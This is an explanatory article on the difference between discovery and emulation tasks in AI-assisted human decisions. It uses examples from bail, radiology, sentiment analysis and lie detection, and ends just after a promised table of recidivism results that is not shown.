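# Discovery and emulation tasks in human-AI decision making: when AI assistance helps people

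## What discovery and emulation tasks are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on many decisions that people still make, such as which defendants to release before trial or which loans to approve. Researchers who study this human-AI decision making often test whether people decide better with the advice than without it, and their results have varied considerably from task to task. One proposed reason is that tasks differ in where their correct answers come from, which is the basis for distinguishing "discovery tasks" from "emulation tasks".

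A judge who considers bail faces a discovery task. The judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. The defendant's later behaviour determines the correct answer, regardless of whether judges agree. An office worker who has to say whether a document is about sport faces an emulation task. A document is about sport if competent readers would say that it is, so no later event can show the worker to be wrong.

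The ground truth for a decision is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores it. In a discovery task, the ground truth comes from a process outside human judgement, such as a later event or a disease. In an emulation task, it comes from human judgement, usually as labels that annotators gave to examples, and developers build the AI to reproduce people's judgements.

AI assistance can look similar in both cases. The judge might see a predicted outcome, a confidence score and a note that earlier arrests influenced the prediction most. The office worker might see the label "sport" with the word "basketball" highlighted. All such outputs count as AI assistance, as long as the person makes the final decision. A person deciding with AI assistance is called a human-AI team, but the term doesn't imply that the person and the AI share responsibility.

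### Where the distinction came from

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) introduced the distinction in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* to help explain why experiments had found little benefit from showing people explanations of AI predictions. Many researchers had expected explanations to help people use the predictions better. A common type, the feature-importance explanation, marks the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. Lai and Tan had reported in 2019 that explanations alone only slightly improved people's ability to spot fake hotel reviews, and Weerts and colleagues had found no improvement when people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

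The three computer scientists argued that machine-learning models serve in two modes, which they called "emulating" and "discovering". Object recognition belongs to the emulating mode. Ordinary people supply the labels because researchers regard people as the gold standard. Someone who can already see that a photograph shows a train needs little help, except perhaps to get through more photographs. Explanations are still useful, mainly to developers, who can use them to look for biases and faults in a model before it runs on its own. When a model outscores people on such a dataset, researchers usually attribute the result to overfitting, meaning that the model has learned quirks of that dataset.

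In the discovering mode, the data record something that happened, such as whether a person on bail committed a crime or whether a reviewer described a real hotel stay. A model can then pick up patterns that people do not notice or would not expect. The paper's title refers to one such pattern, in which a model trained on reviews of Chicago hotels treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This makes sense because people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Highlighting the word does not explain this, so the reader has to guess the reason. Lai and colleagues then tested tutorials as a remedy, but only for detecting fake reviews, so the 2020 paper proposed the distinction between the two modes without comparing them in an experiment.

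A year later, the distinction became part of a more general scheme. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the designs of more than 80 papers that had tested human-AI decisions on human participants. They wanted to know when a finding from one task should hold in another. Grouping tasks by field did not help much, since medicine alone includes both diagnosing cancer and annotating clinical notes. They instead proposed four dimensions, which they did not claim were a complete list.

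Risk is what is at stake, and people may trust advice differently when a mistake would harm someone. Required expertise is the training a decision calls for, which matters because experimenters often recruit online crowdworkers to stand in for judges or doctors. Subjectivity is how much the right answer depends on who is asking. The remaining dimension is emulation versus discovery, which Lai and colleagues thought researchers often overlook when they choose a task. Most of the experiments in the survey used discovery tasks, such as predicting reoffending, detecting deception and predicting income. Only a handful used emulation tasks, and Lai and colleagues suspected that researchers chose these for convenience, since AI benchmarks with human labels are easy to obtain.

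### How far the distinction reaches

The distinction applies only to tasks that have an objective answer. Whether a song recommendation is good depends on the listener, and people disagree about whether a given comment is toxic. In the survey, Lai and colleagues therefore set subjective tasks aside before dividing the rest by the source of their ground truth. Emulation tasks also rest on human judgement, but people largely share that judgement, so a researcher can mark one person's answer as right or wrong. Rewording a question can change whether it is subjective. Which film someone will enjoy is subjective, but which film will take the most money at the box office has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

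Whether a task is discovery or emulation is separate from whether it requires expertise. A doctor who judges whether a heart rate is abnormal performs an emulation task, because the doctor applies an existing medical standard. The same doctor choosing the best treatment for a patient with cancer performs a discovery task, because the right choice depends on biological and social processes beyond the doctor's control. Both decisions require training, but some discovery tasks do not. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) listed the popularity of a tweet alongside the effect of a medical treatment as outcomes of external processes, and anyone can guess whether a tweet will spread.

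Discovery and emulation are also two ends of a continuum, as Lai and colleagues noted when they introduced the terms in 2020. A model that emulates experts can lead to discoveries for novices. For example, an experienced radiologist would learn little from a model trained to reproduce the readings of other experienced radiologists, but a first-year medical student might learn a great deal. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) gave the more everyday example of judging whether an English review is favourable, which may be easy for a native speaker but hard for someone still learning the language.

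Cases like these suggest that the distinction combines the source of the ground truth with how much the decision maker already knows. The two usually go together, because decision makers tend to know the answers that people define. The medical student is an exception, because people define the ground truth for the task but the student could not supply it.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines the two kinds of task by what a person knows. Let f be the function that maps each input to its correct answer, and fᴴ a person's own approximation of it. In an emulation task, fᴴ(X) = f(X) for every input X, so the person would always be right without help. In a discovery task, fᴴ differs from f for at least some inputs. Chen and colleagues add that tasks with human labels generally meet the condition for emulation, and that researchers must decide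 which description fits their experiment.

Taken literally, the condition is so strict that an annotator who occasionally mislabels a document out of boredom would be doing discovery. The source of the ground truth is an easier criterion to apply, because a researcher can look up who or what produced the labels but would have to measure what each participant knows. The source can still be disputed, for instance when arrest records are used to measure crime.

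### Two claims about AI assistance

In their survey, Lai and colleagues made two claims about this distinction that need to be tested against the evidence. The first is that people gain less from AI assistance in emulation tasks than in discovery tasks. They reasoned that people already do emulation tasks so well that researchers treat human performance as the upper bound. Where assistance does raise scores, they suggested, it may only be correcting slips by inattentive crowdworkers.

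The other claim is that findings from emulation tasks may not hold in discovery tasks. In a discovery task, people have to reason about processes outside themselves, and the AI may rely on patterns that seem odd to them. They then also have to work out whether an odd pattern is real or a spurious correlation in the data. Lai and colleagues presented this claim as uncertain and called for future research to examine it. Their survey catalogued how researchers design experiments but did not compare the outcomes, so it tested neither claim.

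Either claim could be true without the other. AI assistance might help people less with sorting documents than with bail decisions, even if the same kind of display works best for both. Or the gains might be equally large but come from catching slips when sorting documents and from learning new patterns when deciding bail. The claim about generalisation probably matters more in practice. Emulation experiments are comparatively easy to run with online participants, but if their results do not carry over, they are poor evidence about courts and hospitals.

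### What counts as help

Both claims depend on what it means for AI to help, and researchers use two standards. Suppose a person judges 100 defendants. The person judges 60 of them correctly when working alone and 65 when shown the AI's predictions. The AI alone judges 68 correctly.

In this example, the performance gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the AI alone and people alone on the same task, is 8 percentage points. The assistance gain, which is how much better a person does with AI assistance than without it, is 5 points. The human-AI team falls 3 points short of the AI alone, so it does not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

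The team's score is invented, but the other two are close to real results. Liu and colleagues asked laypeople to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release, using records that the US Department of Justice had collected. On defendants similar to those in the AI's training data, people alone were right 60.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.4% of the time.

Other researchers use different terms for the same two standards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "human augmentation" for an improvement over the person alone and "synergy" for an improvement over both the person alone and the AI alone. The choice of standard can reverse a conclusion. Across 370 effect sizes, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) reports that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the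 two alone.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern as in the worked example in a series of earlier experiments on AI explanations. In each one, assistance moved people's scores towards the AI's score, but they did not reach it. The table below shows two of these experiments and a recent exception from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), in which people received the AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence.

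| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Assistance gain | Complementary performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 68% | 65% | 5 points | No |
| Predicting income category (Bansal and colleagues) | 65% | 75% | 73% | 8 points | No |
| Predicting the nutrition of a meal (Bansal and colleagues) | 46% | 75% | 74% | 28 points | No |
| Questions on which the AI had low confidence (Xu and colleagues) | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | 9.9 points | Yes, by 0.6 points |

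The nutrition task has by far the largest assistance gain in the table, yet the AI alone would have been slightly more accurate than people using it. Organisations often cannot leave a decision to an AI, however. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges should not use a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk, to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. Where a person has to decide, the assistance gain is the more useful figure. Complementary performance matters most where full automation is a real alternative, because it shows whether keeping a person involved improves accuracy.

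Complementary performance is an awkward standard for emulation tasks. Liu and colleagues pointed out that if people define the right answer, human performance is 100% by definition, and no human-AI team can exceed it. The standard makes sense only if "people alone" means a single fallible person and the ground truth is the majority view of several annotators. Assistance then brings one person's answers into line with the majority's. The claim that people gain less from assistance in emulation tasks has a similar problem. If people are perfect at these tasks by definition, the claim is true by definition. An experiment can refute it only when the participants are individuals who make mistakes.

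The gap between how well people and the AI perform alone complicates any comparison of the two kinds of task. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, identifies who did better alone, the person or the AI, as the strongest predictor of whether AI improved people's performance. If the AI leads by more in the discovery tasks that researchers choose, people may gain more there for that reason, whatever the source of the ground truth. The two explanations are hard to separate because people's weakness at discovery tasks is one cause of a wide gap. But less familiar tasks don't always have wider gaps. When Liu and colleagues tested laypeople, the AI led by about 20 points at guessing professions from short biographies, a task for which most people have strong intuitions, and by about 7 at predicting defendants' behaviour.

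### Overreliance

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. Some researchers define it more broadly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also includes handing a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. This doctor accepts a wrong answer and fails to check it, but a doctor can also fail to check a diagnosis that turns out to be right. The narrow definition counts only cases where the person follows a wrong answer, which makes overreliance easier to measure.

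A team's accuracy does not show how often the person overrelied on the AI. In the worked example, the AI makes 68 correct predictions and 32 wrong ones. There are only two possible answers for each defendant, so anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer. A trusting person might follow 58 of the correct predictions and 25 of the wrong ones, and would score 58 + 7 = 65. A sceptical person might follow 49 of the correct predictions and 16 of the wrong ones, and would also score 65 (49 + 16). The trusting person overrelies in 25 cases and the sceptical person in only 16, but the sceptical person rejects 19 correct predictions, compared with 10 for the trusting person.

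When the AI is better than the person alone, as here, complementary performance requires the team to beat the AI. This happens only if the person corrects more wrong predictions than they reject right ones. The trusting person corrects 7 and rejects 10, and the sceptical person corrects 16 and rejects 19, so both end up 3 points below the AI. Someone who followed every prediction would overrely in all 32 cases where the AI is wrong and still score 68, more than either of them. Reducing overreliance therefore improves decisions only if it prevents more errors than it adds by making people reject right predictions, which is why Liu and colleagues measured agreement with right and wrong predictions separately.

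Also, a person who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake without the AI. The person in the example gets 40 defendants wrong when working alone, and the AI may get some of the same defendants wrong. An experimenter who records only the final answer cannot tell whether the person followed bad advice or would have made the same error alone. To find out, the experimenter can ask for an answer before showing the prediction.

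## How the correct answers are recorded, and where the distinction blurs

Experimenters can measure accuracy, assistance gain or overreliance only against a recorded answer. The definitions of discovery and emulation tasks assume that this answer has one clear source, either an outside process or human judgement. Studies of recorded answers suggest that many come from both. For example, police officers and judges influence what court records contain, and in medicine the "correct" diagnosis is often another doctor's opinion.

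### Proxy labels

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant would commit a crime. Researchers cannot measure this directly from court data because many crimes never lead to an arrest, so they often use rearrest instead. Rearrest is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest.

Rearrest depends on policing as well as crime. Suppose in each of two neighbourhoods, 30 out of every 100 released defendants commit a new crime. Police arrest two-thirds of these offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhood and one-third in the lightly policed one, so the data contain 20 rearrests per 100 defendants in the first and 10 in the second. An AI trained on these data would rate defendants from the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky. A judge who rated both groups as equally risky would be right about crime, but would score worse than the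 AI because the scoring uses rearrests.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, developed a causal framework for such problems. They write Y* for the outcome the decision maker cares about and Y for the proxy the AI learns to predict. A systematic difference between the two is called outcome measurement error. Ordinary accuracy tests cannot detect it, because they compare predictions with Y and nobody has recorded Y*. Purely random errors in the proxy are the least harmful, since an AI can still learn the right pattern from enough cases. When errors differ between groups, as in the two neighbourhoods, the AI learns a false pattern.

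Other discovery tasks have the same problem. Developers have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, but Guerdan and colleagues point out that joining a treatment programme can raise a patient's costs while improving the patient's health. Employers use managers' reviews as a proxy for job performance. Those reviews are human judgements, so an AI that predicts them partly emulates managers, even if the employer wants to know how well someone will work.

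In 2018, Chouldechova and colleagues proposed the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that can expose a weak proxy. It involves imagining an AI that predicts the proxy perfectly and considering what concerns remain. A judge with perfect predictions of rearrest would still know nothing about the crimes that police miss and have to weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk.

### When the decision affects the outcome

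Bail data also have selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for defendants whom a judge released, because a detained defendant cannot be rearrested or miss a court date. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, the data don't show how the other 30 would have behaved. If an AI recommended releasing ten of those 30, no record could show whether it was right.

Selective labels matter more because judges don't release people at random. If judges have detained most young defendants, the data contain few outcomes for young people, and the AI may predict badly for them. Guerdan and colleagues call this selection bias.

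Judges may also use information that the AI lacks, which can cause confounding. Suppose that judges tend to release young defendants whose families come to court, and that family support makes reoffending less likely. An AI that sees only defendants' ages would learn from this unusually safe group that young defendants are fairly safe. It would then underestimate the risk from the young defendants whom judges detained.

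The remaining source of error in the framework is an intervention effect, where the decision changes the outcome. Social workers may help a family whose child is at high risk, and the child may then come to no harm. The data record a good outcome, so an AI trained on them may predict that similar families need no help. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models trained this way underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from an intervention.

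Of the five sources of error, only outcome measurement error can arise when the decision has no effect on the outcome. Many discovery tasks in laboratory experiments are simpler in this way. For example, guessing someone's income from census data or the nutrients in a meal does not change the correct answer. Such tasks may therefore be poor substitutes for bail or child welfare decisions, even though these are also discovery tasks.

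Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on AI-assisted predictions and found that 66 ignored these problems. Those 66 treated the proxy as the real target, gave the person and the AI the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. This could distort measurements of how well people use AI. A participant who rejects a prediction of rearrest because of heavy policing may be reasoning well, but the experimenter will count the answer as an error if the defendant was rearrested. As of 2023, no experiment had separated this kind of justified scepticism from mere reluctance to trust an algorithm.

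Bail is still a discovery task. Police and judges affect which outcomes enter the data, but a judge's prediction that a defendant will be rearrested isn't correct just because the judge made it. However, an AI trained on arrests learns something about police behaviour as well as defendants' behaviour.

### Disagreement among annotators

Emulation tasks have proxies too. Guerdan and colleagues treat annotators' ratings as a proxy for a broader concept, such as whether a comment is toxic. A few annotators' ratings may not match those that most people, or the people affected by the decision, would give.

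Annotators can disagree a great deal. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, describes GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers, including admiration, approval and desire.

Some disagreement comes from annotators being careless or misunderstanding the instructions, but such mistakes may account for only a minority of it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two datasets of people's preferences between AI responses, and that pure annotation error accounted for fewer than 25% of those cases. Preferences are subjective, so they are not strictly emulation tasks. However, annotators also disagree systematically on natural language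 inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers once regarded as objective.

Because of this disagreement, a person's accuracy on an emulation task measures agreement with other people, and it depends on how many people labeled each question. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each annotator independently has a 90% chance of giving the answer most people would give. A participant who is exactly as good as the annotators will agree with any one of them on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If the label is instead the majority vote of three annotators, it matches the usual answer 97.2% of the time, and the same participant scores about 88% because the labels are less noisy.

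If three annotators each independently gave the usual answer 90% of the time, an AI that always gave it would score 90% against any one of them and 97.2% against their majority vote. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data, where large language models generally agreed more closely with the majority vote of three human coders than with the coders individually. An AI can therefore outscore individual people on a task where people define the correct answer.

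The calculation assumes that annotators are all aiming at the same answer and make independent mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) tested this assumption on a natural language inference dataset and found that it fitted poorly. Much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, who each seemed to apply their own interpretation. In that case, adding annotators makes the majority label more stable but does not make the minority's reading a mistake. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about hate speech, where a majority label can hide that a phrase is acceptable in some groups and offensive in others.

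In emulation tasks, an AI trained on majority labels may raise people's scores by catching careless errors or by persuading those with a reasonable minority view to give the majority's answer. Both effects raise the score equally, but only catching a careless error clearly improves the decision.

### Expert opinion as ground truth in medicine

Medical labels can fall on either side of the distinction between discovery and emulation, sometimes for the same task. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months observing how managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools. All five had performed well in their developers' tests. The managers, most of them practising radiologists, then ran their own pilot studies.

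| Tool | Source of the developers' labels | Source of the labels in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Prioritising chest X-rays | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
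| Finding cancer in mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist |
| Classifying breast lesions on ultrasound | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist, with biopsy or three-month follow-up for some cases |

Expert opinion can either define the correct answer or serve as a proxy for it. To estimate a child's bone age, a radiologist compares an X-ray with the images in a medical atlas. Several atlases are in use, and further tests can do little to show which estimate is right, so the expert standard more or less defines the answer, as in other emulation tasks. Whether a patient has pneumonia, by contrast, is a fact about the patient's body that a CT scan might help to establish, and radiologists' opinion of a chest X-ray is a proxy for that fact.

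With the mammogram tool, the source of the labels changed while the task stayed the same. Its developers used biopsies, so an AI that spotted a cancer radiologists had missed would get credit for it. In the hospital's pilot, most labels came from a radiologist's opinion, so the same correct detection could count as a false alarm. Biopsies have limits too, since doctors usually biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. This makes biopsy results selective labels in much the same way as bail outcomes.

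None of the tools met expectations in the pilots. When the managers looked for reasons, they began to doubt the labels as well as the tools. One manager told Lebovitz and colleagues, "There's no gold standard," since nobody knew whether the radiologist's reading was right. Radiologists often disagreed with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. The people who labelled the mammogram cases had also worked without patients' earlier images, which radiologists always consult in practice. The managers still continued with the tools for brain tumours, bone age and chest X-rays. One manager thought the existing method of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement.

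### Predicting pain instead of radiologists' grades

Developers can sometimes turn an emulation task into a discovery task by replacing the label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a study of knee pain by Pierson and colleagues, who built a machine-learning model to remedy a health disparity. In the United States, Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than other patients, even when the disease looks equally severe on X-rays. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the standard way of reading X-rays misses.

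Radiologists usually rate severity with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. An AI trained to predict this grade would emulate radiologists and miss whatever they overlook. Even if it predicted the grade perfectly, it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network mainly to predict the pain score that patients reported, on a scale from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (no pain). They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and other features of the X-rays, to guide it towards medically meaningful patterns. They used 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients for training and 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients for testing. Each observation consisted of an X-ray and the pain score for one knee.

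In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. If damage visible on X-rays caused this gap, the gap should shrink when researchers compare patients with equally severe damage. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced it by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the standard grade did not capture.

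The researchers checked whether the network was predicting pain by inferring patients' race from the images. Its predictions still tracked pain better than the radiologists' grade did within each racial group. Networks trained on diverse samples accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large sample without any Black patients.

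The predictions were far from accurate for individual patients. They explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network used, and they did not test whether doctors would make better decisions with its help. In a simulation, using the network's severity measure instead of the radiologists' grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%.

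The images and the kind of network could have been the same with either label, but the choice of label determined whether the AI could find anything that radiologists did not already know. The new label was still partly a human judgement, since patients rated their own pain. But the radiologist who would use the AI had no authority over those ratings and could not determine them from the X-ray.

### Sentiment analysis

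Sentiment analysis, which usually means deciding whether a review is favourable, has a similar structure. Reviewers typically give a star rating, which researchers use as the label. A reader who disagrees with the rating is counted as wrong, however many other readers agree with them. Sentiment analysis therefore looks like a discovery task if the only test is whether the answer comes from outside the decision maker's own judgement.

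Liu and colleagues nevertheless place it closer to emulation, because people can generally understand what a text means and developers build AI to copy this ability.

A comparison with fake hotel reviews supports the classification. A hotel reviewer also knows whether the stay was real, so the answer in both tasks depends on a fact about the reviewer. But someone who writes a favourable review usually wants to make that opinion clear, while someone who writes a fake review tries to hide that it is fake. Readers can therefore tell whether a review is favourable, but often cannot tell whether it is fake.

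Sentiment analysis is best treated as an emulation task, but not a pure one. Some reviews are sarcastic, and others mix praise and criticism so much that the rating is hard to guess. For these, the reader has to predict the rating the reviewer chose, and an AI may have learned patterns in how people assign stars that the reader does not know. Experiments in which human-AI teams did well on sentiment may therefore include some cases that resemble discovery.

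### Ranking tasks by distance from human judgement

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Position*. They argue that people construct every ground truth, even when an instrument measures it directly, because someone has to choose what to measure and which categories to use. They describe an AI that classified terrain on Mars into 14 categories with 74% accuracy. After researchers merged the categories into five, a newly trained AI reached 92% on the same pixels. Changing the categories could presumably also change a performance gap between people and AI, even if neither got better at the task.

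A popular dataset is used to train AI systems to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its labels come from a field guide, and whoever prepared the data counted mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. An AI trained on this dataset learns expert opinion combined with a cautious rule, although whether a mushroom makes someone ill does not depend on what experts think.

As the mushroom case also suggests, choosing the question and the method of recording does not always let people choose the answer. Once researchers have decided to record rearrests within two years, no judge's opinion can change whether a particular defendant was rearrested. If readers changed their minds about what counts as sport, however, the correct label would change too.

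Tasks therefore still fall on a scale from emulation to discovery, according to how far the answer lies beyond human judgement, even if they don't divide cleanly into two groups. Deciding whether a document is about sport belongs near the emulation end. Sentiment analysis is a little further along, because the correct answer is what the writer felt, but readers can usually tell what that was. Diagnosing a chest disease is further still, because the disease is a fact about the patient even when the recorded label is a doctor's opinion. Predicting a defendant's future behaviour, or a patient's pain from an X-ray, is near the discovery end.

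Such a ranking is enough to test the claim that people gain less from AI assistance in emulation tasks, since the claim implies that gains tend to grow towards the discovery end. But a researcher has to check which labels an experiment used before placing it in the ranking. Two experiments on detecting breast cancer could belong in different places if one scored its participants against biopsies and the other against a radiologist's opinion.

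## How well people do on discovery tasks without AI

Lai and colleagues expected AI assistance to help more in discovery tasks partly because people find these tasks hard. They attribute this difficulty to having to reason about social and biological processes that are not innate to human intelligence. Such reasoning can be hard for several reasons. Each piece of evidence may be only weakly related to the outcome. People may find out late, or never, whether they were right. They may ignore a genuine pattern because it looks so implausible. There may also be too little information for anyone to predict the outcome reliably.

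If the available information doesn't determine the outcome, neither people nor an AI that sees the same information can predict it reliably. But weak evidence, poor feedback and implausible patterns are likely to impair people's predictions more than those of an AI that has learned from thousands of recorded outcomes.

### The lens model

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in the 1950s, can separate some of these difficulties. It treats a judgement as an inference from cues, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier arrests. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe the statistical version. A researcher collects many cases with known cues, judgements and outcomes, and then takes four steps:

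1. Fit an equation that predicts the outcome by giving each cue a weight. The correlation between its predictions and the real outcomes is the predictability of the task, Rₑ.
2. Fit another equation that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. The correlation between its predictions and the judgements is the person's consistency, Rₛ, which is low if the person treats similar cases differently.
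3. Correlate the predictions of the two equations. The result, called matching or G, is high if the person gives the cues roughly the weights that best predict the outcome.
4. Correlate the errors of the two equations. The result, C, is above zero if the person picks up something useful that the equations miss, such as a cue that the researcher did not record.

The person's accuracy, rₐ, is the correlation between judgements and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It follows from the other four numbers:

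rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Suppose a judge rates the risk of many defendants, with a predictability of 0.5, a consistency of 0.8 and a matching of 0.9. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Training that gave the judge perfect consistency and the ideal weights would raise this to at most 0.5. To do better, the judge would need something that the equations lack. For example, if C were 0.1, the untrained judge's accuracy would be about 0.41.

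A task can be highly predictable even when every cue is weak. Suppose ten uncorrelated cues each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. The squares of the correlations add up, so the predictions of an equation that uses all ten can have a correlation of √(10 × 0.3²), or about 0.95, with the outcome. A person who uses only two cues can reach at most 0.42. Weak cues therefore put people at a disadvantage to equations if people struggle to combine many cues, whereas low predictability limits both.

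*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) combines five decades of lens-model studies, covering 249 tasks from 86 papers. Hartwig and Bond report its averages in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) as 0.56 for accuracy, 0.80 for predictability, 0.81 for consistency and 0.80 for matching. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies in which the correct answer was another person's judgement, so these figures mostly describe discovery tasks. They show that people have some skill at such tasks, although most of the tasks came from laboratories and many had only two or three cues.

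More detailed results from the 2007 version, which covered a slightly different set of 259 tasks, suggest that additional cues do reduce matching. Average matching was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more. Predictability was almost unrelated to either matching or consistency across all the tasks, so people used the cues about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. They were less accurate in noisy tasks because the cues predicted the outcome less well.

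### Detecting lies

Lie detection is an extreme case of low predictability. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

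Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, analysed 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists had no advantage. People who were more confident in their judgements weren't significantly more accurate either.

One explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars behave differently with their eyes, yet avoiding someone's gaze has almost no correlation with lying. Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to test this explanation. They took 0.21 as the typical accuracy of lie detection, expressed as a correlation. From other studies they estimated a predictability of 0.36 and a consistency of 0.63. No study had reported matching, so they calculated it from the formula, assuming that C was zero:

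G = 0.21 / (0.36 × 0.63) ≈ 0.93

People therefore seem to rely on roughly the right cues, despite what they say about eye contact. They tend to disbelieve accounts that lack detail, and liars do give slightly fewer details. Perfect matching would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If lies were as predictable as the average outcome in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, the same people's accuracy would be about 0.47. Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that C may be slightly above zero, in which case matching would be between 0.73 and 0.86, but weak cues would still be the main problem.

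The lens model includes only the cues that researchers thought to measure. If an unmeasured pattern gave liars away, the model would show low predictability instead of poor matching. The analysis may therefore understate how often people miss patterns that seem implausible.

Patterns such as the link between the word "Chicago" and fake hotel reviews go against most people's task intuition, which is what they already know or believe about how a task's inputs relate to its answer. Ignoring such patterns is often sensible, because any large dataset contains coincidences, but it also causes people to miss some real patterns.

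### Clinical and statistical prediction

Even people who weigh the cues well can predict less accurately than a simple formula, because the formula always gives identical cases the same answer. The psychologist Paul Meehl started a long debate in 1954 by comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the information mentally, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. In most of the studies he reviewed, the rule did at least as well as the expert.

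Courts still hear both clinical and actuarial predictions. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, explains that a clinical evaluator decides which facts to consider and how to combine them, while an actuarial instrument fixes both. One instrument assigns points for 12 risk factors and estimates a person's risk from the reoffending rates of people with similar scores. Structured professional judgement is a compromise in which the evaluator must consider a fixed list of factors but decides how to combine them.

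Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest how much inconsistency lowers people's accuracy. An equation that predicts a person's judgements contains no information about the outcomes beyond what the person had, but it applies the person's own weights the same way every time. The estimated accuracy of these equations, G × Rₑ, averaged 0.64 across the tasks, compared with 0.55 for the people. This estimate comes from the formula, not from testing the equations on new cases. The equations' advantage was smaller when people had more expertise, and when they had to find the cues themselves instead of receiving a list.

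### Predicting reoffending

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that laypeople could predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. They showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants, and each participant predicted whether each of 50 defendants would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven features, such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences, while COMPAS could use 137. Participants were right 62% of the time on average. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), their pooled predictions were 67% accurate and COMPAS was 65.2% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

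In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants learned the correct answer after each decision (outcome feedback), and the descriptions contained only a few highly relevant facts. The share of defendants who reoffended (the base rate) was also close to half, so participants who didn't know how common reoffending is were at little disadvantage.

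Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. They chose at random who received feedback, and they added datasets with lower base rates. The table shows accuracy on the two datasets from COMPAS records. For people with feedback, the figures cover only their last ten predictions, to allow them time to learn.

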